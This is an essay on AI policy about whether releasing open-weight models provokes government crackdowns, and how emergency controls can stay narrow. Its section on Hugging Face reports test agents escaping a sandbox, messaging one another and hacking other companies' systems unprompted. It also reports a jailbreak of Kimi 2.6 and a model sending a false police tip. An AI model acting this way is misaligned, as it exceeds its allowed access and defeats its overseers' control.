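A president who tried to seize an AI developer outright would face a serious legal obstacle. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3 because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Congress could authorize a seizure of an AI developer after an attack, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest developers.

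The most complete American precedent for state ownership is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that owned all the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that could make it. Inventors could not patent devices useful only for atomic weapons. Information about making weapons or nuclear fuel was secret from the moment someone thought of it until the Commission declassified it. Courts could impose the death penalty for the worst disclosures.

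Even then, companies such as General Electric ran plants for the government under contract. Congress let private firms operate reactors under licence in 1954 and own nuclear fuel in 1964, eighteen years after the original Act. The government's monopoly on ownership of the fuel therefore lasted fifteen years longer than the American monopoly on the bomb, which ended when the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The secrecy rules are still in force and were the basis for the case against The Progressive.

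One important difference from AI is that the government had built the atomic project itself during the war, so it had almost no private industry to take over. Plutonium also came from a few enormous plants, which the Commission could physically control. A government might control the largest AI data centres in a similar way, but it could not control an open model's weights like this once they are on thousands of disks. The Act also did not follow an attack on the United States by a private group, so it provides little evidence about how often such attacks lead to nationalization.

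### Why take over a laboratory that can't recall its model?

Taking over OpenAI after the hospital attack would not remove any copies of the model the attackers used, and if that model was Chinese, OpenAI would not have developed it. A government might still have reasons to take over the company.

The best reason to nationalize AI is to control the next model, which matters more than the last one. Officials may believe that a model ten times better at hacking is a year away, and that no private company should decide whether to release it or how well to guard it. They would also want the best closed models to help repair systems at hospitals, banks and power stations in the few months before open models catch up, and might not trust a company with paying customers to put that work first.

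Open models could also lead to state ownership of AI without an attack. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, argues that free models discourage private investment in better ones, and that the state would end up providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". He calls this "full AI communism". Stout, replying for the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Companies can earn money by running, adapting and supporting software that anyone may copy, as many have done with the Linux operating system. But if open competitors drove prices low enough, a government might have to pay for the next model or go without it.

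The case against ownership is that a government can get almost everything on this list by easier means. It can delay a release with an export letter and buy defensive work through a contract. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders first, and security rules can protect model weights from theft. A purchase would take months of legislation, whereas the June letter took one evening and cost the government nothing up front. After a purchase, some of the best researchers might also leave, and officials would be blamed for whatever the models did next.

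So ownership would become plausible mainly if these cheaper methods failed because courts blocked the orders, or because the companies refused to obey them or ran out of money. A president is more likely to direct the companies by letter and contract, which can give much of the same control. But after an attack, it could matter a great deal that a private company can refuse to let the government use its model for mass surveillance, as Anthropic did, and take the government to court over the consequences. The director of a state laboratory could resign, but would have much less power to refuse.

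## Does spreading open models invite the concentration it is meant to prevent?

Spreading open models could invite concentration, but only if it raises the risk of a lasting crackdown by more than it lowers the risk that power concentrates in some other way. Nobody has measured either effect. The sharpest government and company responses of 2026 followed events involving closed models. This weakens the argument that open models would provoke a crackdown, but doesn't refute it, because no open model has yet been blamed for a disaster.

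### Why might a lockdown be hard to avoid?

Leicht makes the best case for expecting governments to clamp down, whether or not people approve. He argues that states guard their monopoly on violence and have taken control of powerful technologies such as tanks, missiles and supercomputers. In his account, the printing press escaped because governments of the time were too weak to stop it, and encryption escaped because software is so hard to control. Frontier AI depends on large data centres, enormous investments and the government's goodwill, so a modern state has far more ways to control it.

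Leicht expects open models to come under pressure first because their developers can't offer the same assurances as developers of closed models. Before the administration accepted the release of Fable 5, Anthropic had to explain at length how its classifiers, the programs that screen out dangerous requests, would work. Users can run an open-weight model without its classifiers. But officials can also ask whether a rival could copy a closed model by training on its answers, whether a customer could trick it, or whether a spy could steal it. Developers can usually say honestly only that this is unlikely or would take time, and Leicht doubts that such answers will satisfy an intelligence official.

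On this account, a government restricts open models first, but they are not the reason it wants control. If so, developers who kept their models closed might only delay a lockdown. Leicht doesn't recommend closing their models. He calls his outlook "optimistic fatalism", meaning that the state will step in but people outside it can still influence how concentrated the new authority becomes.

Leicht is more fatalistic than the record justifies. The government withdrew the Fable 5 order after 18 days, and officials backed away from the strongest measures against Kimi K3. Leicht would reply that developers now ask before they release anything, and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request supports that claim.

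### Are some models too dangerous to publish anyway?

One case for restriction doesn't depend on how governments would react to an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a test for which technologies should spread. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) Under this test, everyone should have technologies that help defenders more than attackers, but governments should limit the spread of those that help attackers more and could cause catastrophic harm. The paper treats it as debatable whether to restrict technologies that give attackers the advantage but allow only local damage.

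They think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a virus can spread while scientists are still working on a treatment. They say the same of power and water systems, which can go years without security updates. Operators may be unable to switch a system off to update it, or the company that wrote the software may have closed. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much less exposed.

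The most specific proposal from Hendrycks and his co-authors is an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, which would not affect most open models. They also oppose a single government project to build the most advanced AI, which they expect rivals to sabotage. Someone can therefore favour limits on open models without wanting one government to own the technology.

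They also want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale, a record of each resale and software that reports each chip's location. The comparison is limited because AI chips can do almost any kind of computing, while uranium in large quantities is useful mainly for bombs and electricity. A government can guard uranium without watching the people who use the electricity. To make sure nobody is using AI chips dangerously, it would have to look at what everybody is using them for, and nobody has found a reliable way to identify the dangerous work while keeping the rest private.

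Whoever ran such a system would have great power and might use it to stay in office. In a country whose democracy was already weakening, this could lead to permanent authoritarian rule, which would itself be a catastrophe. Most of what Hendrycks and colleagues propose is much milder, since a chip's location reveals little about what its owner does with it. The danger would grow if a government found location records inadequate and began to inspect what the chips were computing.

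### Does restriction centralize power by itself?

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems, thinks the attempt to make AI safe could itself produce the concentration that people fear. He wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to proposals to license the developers of advanced models.

Howard starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm. A regulator that required this guarantee could approve only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, and never the release of the model behind it. The few people inside the companies would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the officials supposed to regulate them. Other people would try to steal the weights or get themselves appointed to the licensing board.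 Howard also thought that strict enforcement would eventually require surveillance of personal computers, because volunteers could pool their machines to train a model.

If Howard is right, giving up open models to avoid a crackdown means accepting now much of the loss that a crackdown would cause, even though the crackdown might never come. He compares this to the story of Oedipus, whose attempts to escape a prophecy fulfilled it. According to the backlash argument, supporters of openness make the same kind of mistake, because spreading open models to prevent concentration helps bring it about.

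Events have weakened some of Howard's case. Volunteers with gaming computers have not become serious competitors, and the leading open models come from companies with data centres. Openness therefore also depends on a few companies, which can stop publishing weights at any time, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship model. Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI and leave development alone, because he thought a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. But OpenAI was testing models internally when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Testing is a kind of use, but rules for high-risk applications such as medicine would not have covered it.

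His central objection is still a good one, but it applies much more strongly to a broad licensing system than to a rule that a handful of developers must test their most capable models.

### Could better defences make the choice unnecessary?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the effort into protecting likely targets of attack. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they contrast nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them, with resilience, or preparing so that attacks do less damage. They argue that nonproliferation becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that it makes society more fragile, because a fault in one of a few approved models would affect everyone who relies on it.

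Many defences work better outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but a mail filter can check where the link goes. In an earlier analysis that Howard cites, Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that companies could capture the regulators meant to license them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, starts from the fear of concentrated power. In "My Techno-Optimism" (2023) he proposed "d/acc", which roughly means speeding up defensive technologies, particularly ones that work without a central authority. Cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases and more secure software would all protect people without anyone having to watch them. Such defences would make a successful attack less likely, and would weaken the case for surveillance after one because the government would have another way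 to keep people safe.

Buterin was open to emergency controls as a last resort. In January 2025 he suggested that the world might need to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies. These bodies could only approve all the chips or none, so nobody could keep their own running while shutting down a rival's.

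Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, takes a position between the two camps. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), he expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers in computer security. For example, a small hospital could have an AI system that watches its network all night and installs every security patch. He is less sure about biology. He sees refusals by AI models as a way to "buy time" for other defences, because open models keep improving and the information will get out. He wants restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, and opposes broad ones based on hypothetical dangers.

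Barak may be right about computer security at some times, and Hendrycks and colleagues at others. Attackers can adopt a new tool the day it appears, while a hospital has to find the money and replace old equipment. Resilience does little against an attack that happens before the defences are ready, and one attack in the years before then could be enough to start a crackdown.

Barak also imagines how this might happen. People lose their jobs and blame AI. Public opposition slows the building of data centres, so computing power becomes scarce and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the general public, so only the AI companies and the national security agencies can still use the best ones. China stops publishing open models and begins a secret programme,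 and eventually one side is tempted to strike first.

He offers this as an illustration and assigns it no probability. The scenario closely resembles the later steps of the backlash argument, but the terrorists in it could have used any model, open or closed. The government reacts so strongly because the public was already angry.

### What happened at Hugging Face?

The most serious AI incident of 2026 began inside a company that tries to keep its best models under control. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks got around the restrictions, left messages for one another and searched other companies'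 systems for the answers.

Between July 10 and 13, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data, though no person had told them to. Many had read that the test they were taking checked how they reached an answer as well as the answer itself, so they kept attacking after they had what they needed to pass. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

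Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what was happening. OpenAI later asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they produced 91 pages, although OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13.

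Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the attacker might have used a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model that had none. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement two days later.

For those five days, it was reasonable to suspect an open model. That same week, American officials were considering action against Kimi K3. If OpenAI had kept no records, or had taken three months to check them, people could easily have come to suspect a Chinese open model that had nothing to do with the attack.

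Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in gives some support to the case for openness. The company relied on the open model GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on closed models treated its investigators as attackers. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also kept the stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company. But Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Developers of those models could solve much of the problem by giving verified investigators fuller access. The company also used GLM-5.2 only after the break-in, to understand what had happened.

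The signatories of July's industry letter go further and claim that open models make it easier to develop safeguards. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, CBS News reports.

### Why did closed models draw the strongest response?

After the attack, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its most important training runs and tightened its security. It called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that other developers' models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities. (OpenAI earns its money from closed models, so it has an interest in that warning, though the measured gap between open and closed models suggests it is right.)

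The government's response was milder. Its testing framework for closed models reached AI companies two weeks after OpenAI's admission, but the framework carried out an order that Trump had signed in June. Xinhua reports that submitting a model was voluntary, but that some people in the industry thought it would be risky to release a model without submitting it. Conner describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

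The White House announced the accord with six companies in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a turn towards a lighter approach, which Trump called "self-policing". The companies promised, among other things, to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. This promise closely fits the July attack, though the attack may not have prompted it.

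Two House committee chairmen opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. But by mid-November, Reuters reported, the administration had not restricted or punished the Chinese developers. The chip rule announced that week did restrict them but did not stop anyone from using an open model. Nothing the government did about open models in 2026 was as abrupt as the June order against Fable 5.

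Leicht thinks this pattern is temporary. The most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, so the first alarming incidents involve those models too. He admits he would be tempted to cite the record to argue for spreading models widely, but says this would be dishonest, because criminals and careless developers will eventually have the same abilities. If open models stay four to eight months behind, then sometime between November 2026 and March 2027 one could match the system that attacked Hugging Face.

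The pattern could also last. Officials can control a closed model with one letter to one company, so they may intervene often and on thin evidence. They can't control an open model so easily, and may do nothing until an attack forces them to act drastically. Government power would then grow in frequent, small steps with closed models and in rare but much larger ones with open models. One year without a major attack isn't enough to show which kind of model would centralize power more.

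### A comparison with invented numbers

Let *b* be the chance that control over AI becomes concentrated without any crisis. A few companies might win the market, for example, or a government might take over gradually. Let *q* be the chance that control becomes concentrated through a crisis, provided that it isn't already. To find *q*, multiply the chance of a crisis by the chance that it brings sweeping measures, and then by the chance that those measures last. The total risk is

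*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*.

The second part includes (1 − *b*) because a crisis can make this difference only if power has not already concentrated. Every input in the table is invented. "Restriction" here means a policy that succeeds in keeping capable models closed.

| | Diffusion | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration without a crisis (*b*) | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of a crisis | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that a crisis brings sweeping measures | 50% | 50% |
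| Chance that the measures last | 50% | 50% |
| Concentration through a crisis (*q*) | 10% | 5% |
| Total risk | 19% | 24% |

The total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19 for diffusion and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24 for restriction, so diffusion is safer here even though it doubles the chance of a crisis.

Modest changes reverse the ranking. With everything else unchanged, restriction becomes safer once *q* under diffusion passes about 15.6 percent. This would happen if the chance of a crisis were above 62 percent instead of 40, or if the chance of sweeping measures were above 78 percent instead of 50. Restriction would also be safer if it were gentle enough to keep its *b* below about 14.7 percent.

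At the first of these tipping points, diffusion raises *q* by 10.6 percentage points and lowers *b* by 10. These changes are close in size because the formula equals *b* + *q* − *bq*, and *bq* is tiny when both risks are small. Total risk is then roughly *b* + *q*, so diffusion increases it only if it raises *q* by more than it lowers *b*. Evidence that open models make attacks more likely is therefore not enough to establish the backlash argument.

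Much of these writers' disagreement is about how the two columns differ. Howard thinks restriction raises *b* steeply, which favours diffusion. Hendrycks and colleagues propose banning the publication of a few extremely dangerous models, which might lower the chance of a crisis while hardly changing *b*. Leicht's account could support either side, because he thinks incidents at closed developers already tighten control, which would make *q* high in both columns, but he also expects worse incidents once the same abilities spread.

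A country that restricts only its own developers could get the drawbacks of both restriction and openness. Suppose the United States did this while Chinese companies kept publishing open models, and the chance of a crisis fell only from 40 percent to 35. With *b* still at 20 percent, the total risk would be 27 percent, higher than in either column of the table.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and they can't be estimated from cross-country research, which hasn't established how much of the democratic decline that accompanies emergencies is caused by the emergencies themselves. The formula also treats every kind of concentration as equally bad, although a market with three dominant companies is much less bad than a police state.

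Finally, it covers only the risk to the distribution of power, not the deaths an attack would cause. A policy that halved the chance of a deadly attack might be worth having even if it did nothing to prevent a crackdown. The best argument for restricting a particular model may therefore be simply that it could help someone commit mass murder.

### Does the argument give in to a threat?

Suppose a government announced that it would start monitoring everyone's computers if anyone used an open model in an attack. Developers who stopped publishing weights in response would be rewarding the threat, and officials might learn to make more threats. The argument for withholding weights to avoid a crackdown could be used against encryption or street protests, since a government might overreact to the abuse of either. It also seems to blame the wrong people, because officials who respond to a crime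 by spying on the innocent are responsible for the spying.

This is a strong objection to giving in to a deliberate threat, but the backlash argument is mostly a prediction about panic. Refusing to give in may discourage someone from making threats, but it can't discourage panic, because a frightened official isn't bargaining. Leicht sees the American moves so far as hurried reactions, neither malicious nor cunning. If he is right, developers should take the likely reaction into account even if it would be unjust.

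They should still ask who benefits from the prediction. Companies that sell access to closed models gain if people believe open models endanger freedom, and so do officials who already wanted more surveillance. When the prediction comes from either group, it needs good evidence.

The objection also implies that the risk can be reduced in a second way, by making sweeping measures less likely after an attack. In the invented example, cutting their probability under diffusion from 50 to 25 percent would lower *q* to 5 percent and the total risk from 19 to 14.5 percent. Halving the chance of a crisis would lower *q* by the same amount, but if that required keeping models closed, *b* would rise to 20 percent and the total risk to 24 percent.

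### Does it support safer release instead?

Even if the backlash argument were entirely correct, it would not show that developers should stop publishing weights. Most open models are too weak to contribute much to a major attack. For the few that might, a developer could delay release by some months while others used closed models to find and fix software flaws. It could also leave dangerous biology out of the training data, or publish a smaller version. Leicht urges supporters of open models to fund research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones, so that developers can remove the dangerous abilities and users can't easily restore them.

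If this worked, it could be better than either policy in the table. Suppose safer release raised *b* only from 10 to 11 percent and cut the chance of a crisis from 40 to 25 percent. With the other inputs unchanged, *q* would be 6.25 percent and the total risk about 16.6 percent.

Whether it would work depends on safeguards that are still unreliable. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, recently spent a week on Moonshot's open model Kimi 2.6 and got it to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard did this without retraining the model, by interfering with its instructions and getting it to respond as if it were in a safe test environment. A delay doesn't rely on safeguards, but it helps only against dangers that people can fix in the meantime. Engineers can fix flaws in a browser in six months, but instructions for making a biological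 virus would be just as dangerous after the wait.

The standard for release matters as much as the technique. If developers had to prove that nobody could misuse a model, they could not publish a capable one, just as knife makers could not sell knives under the same rule. That would in effect be the licensing system Howard warned about. A narrower standard could depend on whether a model helps beginners with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon more than the internet does. Researchers already know how to test this, though the trials are slow and expensive.

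An American standard would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai. But China's government has its own reasons to keep some abilities from spreading, as its proposed export ban on AI tools for attacking infrastructure suggests. An agreement limited to a few abilities that both governments fear would be much easier to reach than one covering open models in general.

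## How can emergency controls be kept narrow and temporary?

Governments can do the most to keep emergency controls narrow by acting before an emergency, when they can make attacks less damaging and decide what evidence would justify a restriction. After an attack, the best safeguard is probably a rule that every control expires unless the legislature votes to renew it, with a larger majority required each time. But the rule fails if a president can use a less strict law instead.

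### Making attacks harder

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and verify who the customer is. This hinders an attacker whichever AI model he uses, but he can still order from a company that screens carelessly. In a test described in 2024, MIT researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The screening software also has to keep up with AI. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that it could miss dangerous proteins that had been redesigned with AI. After an update, it caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

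Faster software repairs would do the same for hospitals and power stations. The usual problem is that organizations don't install them. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw it exploited. Money and staff would help more than new legal powers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants more of both for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps hospitals and local governments defend their networks.

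Developers can also leave hazardous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats. The resulting models were no worse at other tasks, and 10,000 steps of retraining failed to teach them the subject. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. They were also small, and a well-funded attacker could retrain for longer. Filtering will probably do less against hacking, because a model that is good at programming has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

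### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers base how openly they release a model on how safe they can show it to be. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model crosses a danger threshold but is useful to science, the developer would let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could experiment on the model in a "sandbox" without getting the weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests.

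Each developer currently sets its own standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. OpenAI delayed an open model that summer to run more safety tests. Before releasing the model in August, the company retrained a copy to be as dangerous as it could manage, and concluded that even this version stayed below its danger threshold. Testing a deliberately retrained copy is the right kind of test for a model that anyone can alter, though OpenAI chose the threshold itself.

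Vetted access can fail completely after one leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Tiered access also gives power to whoever assigns the tiers. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models. A published test that outsiders can repeat at least lets people challenge such a decision.

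### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

If officials decide before a crisis what would justify a restriction, they will find it harder to lower that standard afterwards. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) set out a way to do this for NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open models but did not rule out future restrictions.

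NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and then act if necessary. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. They would count only the marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add to that of closed models and other existing technology. A restriction would require "significant evidence of risk", and the added risk would have to substantially outweigh the added benefit.

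A sample table in the appendix shows how this might work for a weapon built with a model's help. The suggested response depends on how much training the builder needs and how hard the materials are to get. If an average person could build the weapon despite strict controls on the materials, the suggested response is to restrict models. If building it takes a specialized doctorate but anyone can order the materials, the suggestion is to restrict the materials but not the models. If it takes a doctorate and the government already regulates the materials heavily, the suggestion is to do nothing.

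NTIA also wanted officials to track how long open models take to match closed ones, because that lag is how long they have to decide. With a lag of four to eight months, a government that tests a closed model on its release has roughly that long to prepare for an open equivalent.

This plan largely lapsed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the work. In August 2026, the White House told AI companies that its voluntary testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CAISI has tested some of these models anyway, so part of the monitoring survives. But no American agency appears to have published thresholds of the kind NTIA proposed, so officials would have to devise them after an attack.

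Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued against detailed rules because a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it came into force. His concern is reasonable for some rules. NTIA noted that Biden's order defined powerful models partly by their size, and that a small Meta model soon outperformed a much larger predecessor that met the definition. A threshold based on what a model helps people do should stay useful longer, but it requires someone to test the models.

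### Planning and rehearsing the response

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies. In one of them, users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. The paper recommends written plans with set triggers for activating them, regular drills, a hotline staffed by specialists, and a unit that forecasts dangerous capabilities and coordinates the departments. It also recommends deciding each agency's role in advance. Agencies that already know their roles have less reason to ask for new powers in the first week of a crisis.

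Officials have since done some of this. CISA ran its first exercise on an AI security incident with companies in June 2024. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting a system, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

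However, the guidance mainly concerns agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take, as happened in 2026. A terrorist's deliberate use of an open model falls outside that definition, and only the terrorist has the logs.

Drills can reveal problems that nobody then fixes. In 2019 the US health department rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which exposed confusion over which agency was in charge. Much the same confusion returned a few months later with COVID-19.

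### Finding the cause before choosing the remedy

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes, can compel people to hand over evidence but can't regulate anyone, so it has no rules of its own to defend and gains no new authority by finding a particular cause. A similar agency for AI incidents could tell Congress whether an open model had mattered in an attack before Congress restricted open models.

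AI companies now largely investigate themselves. Hoefer reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company did not detect this until late September. The police complained about the delay.

Two bills would create an outside investigator. Senator Ed Markey's September bill proposes an independent five-member board with subpoena power, which would have to publish its findings (ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two House members introduced in November, would put a board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says this board would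 have no enforcement power and would not assign legal liability.

Markey's version is safer from political control, which recent history suggests is important. The Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacks of American telephone companies. An administration could do the same to a board inside CISA.

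Hoefer warns that liability could make companies less candid, because anyone suing them could use an honest account of what went wrong. Aviation law deals with this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, while letting victims prove their case with other evidence.

One weakness in the NTSB's record is that its investigations are slow. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the final report took about a year. The PATRIOT Act, by comparison, became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. But the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes within six weeks of the collision, so an agency investigating AI incidents could also report early on the few facts that matter most.

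The other weakness is that nobody has to follow the board's recommendations. Since 2008, the board has recommended equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft (WTOP News, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths*, 2026). NTSB Chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that a bill requiring it would have prevented the collision, and that Congress could make the board's recommendations binding by referring to them in a law (Roll Call, *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash*, 2026). In July 2026 she was still urging Congress to end its standoff over the reforms (Shepardson, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, 2026).

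An attack with an open model would be harder to investigate than a plane crash, because there may be no record of how the model was used. Investigators could subpoena hosting sites and cloud companies, but if they could demand everyone's download records, they would be running the surveillance that the board was supposed to make unnecessary. The law should limit each subpoena to a particular attack and its suspects.

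### Dividing the oversight

Leicht wants to spread authority over AI so that intelligence agencies don't end up with all of it. He worries especially about classification, because once the important information is secret, these agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide, and outsiders can't check the argument. So he wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a basic law soon, and independent evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models. He also wants to protect whistleblowers. In one scenario in Wasil and colleagues' paper, worried employees at an AI company don't know whom in the government to contact.

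Washington has instead been moving toward giving defence and intelligence officials a larger role. Hoefer reports that the White House put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing how AI companies report incidents. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the NSA review powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer said in November that outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But the government grants those clearances, so it could give them to outside testers.

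Leicht doesn't claim that his remedies would stop a government determined to take control. He thinks they can work because many officials would rather not be responsible for AI and would welcome someone competent to share the job. That is plausible when there is no crisis, but after an attack the same officials may not want to explain why they left the decision to a non-profit. Evaluators that depend on AI companies for money or access would then also have trouble claiming to be independent.

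Congress may soon be a stronger check. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. But some of those chairs were lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

### Do sunset clauses end powers?

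Sunset clauses sometimes end emergency powers, but legislatures more often renew them. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, and the powers were due to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing and replacing the Act until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. In a 2012 study of Australia's anti-terrorism laws, Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams found that sunset clauses had had little effect. Some of the deadlines were ten years away, and parliament did not always review the powers properly before extending them.

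Canada is the best example of a sunset clause ending emergency powers. After 9/11, its parliament let police arrest people preventively and let judges compel testimony about terrorism, but only for five years. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against an extension, and both powers lapsed for six years. Parliament brought them back in April 2013, days after the Boston Marathon bombing.

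In theory, frequent renewal deadlines should work better than distant ones. If a power has a 90 percent chance of being renewed at each vote and the votes are independent, it has a 35 percent chance of lasting through ten annual votes (0.9^10), compared with 90 percent for a single vote after ten years. In practice, the votes aren't independent because legislators get used to renewing a power, as they did with the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions before making most of them permanent.

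In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), Yale constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the following two 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. A government should be able to get those votes if the danger is obvious, but as doubts grow, legislators can end the emergency by withholding them. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency.

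France's state of emergency shows what such a rule might change. In May 2016 the National Assembly approved the third extension by 46 votes to 20, with most deputies absent. That was 69.7 percent of the votes, just short of the 70 percent Ackerman's rule would have required. The government would presumably have brought in more supporters if needed. Two months later, after the Nice attack, the Assembly approved another extension by 489 to 26, which no threshold below 95 percent would have stopped. The rule would also require only a simple majority again if a new attack started a new emergency.

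South Africa's constitution already has a milder version of the rule, requiring a 60 percent vote for every extension after the first. During COVID-19, the government avoided this requirement by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which let a minister extend the powers month by month without a vote. The state of disaster lasted two years. A strict emergency law therefore needs a clause that stops officials from using a looser law for the same purpose.

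Records can also outlast the emergency power that produced them. A law can require officials to delete them, which is practical even on a large scale. Britain deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 against its practice of keeping the profiles of people who had not been convicted. Deletion also has to cover any AI models trained on the records, because the models retain some of the information. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a photo app company delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and an emergency law could include the same requirement.

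### An emergency order in outline

Suppose sixty patients have died in the hospital attack, and police have found an open model on a suspect's laptop. Suppose also that Congress has already passed a law that lets the commerce secretary issue an emergency order. The table compares a narrow order with a broad one.

| Choice | Narrow order | Broad order | Who gains power from the broad order |
|---|---|---|---|
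| Trigger | An attack has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, there is evidence that the attackers used a named model, and they could soon use it again | The secretary finds that open models threaten national security | The secretary, who can act without an attack |
| Scope | Hosting sites and cloud companies stop offering that model and altered copies of it | They block all models of similar ability and hand over download records | Security agencies, which learn who uses open models |
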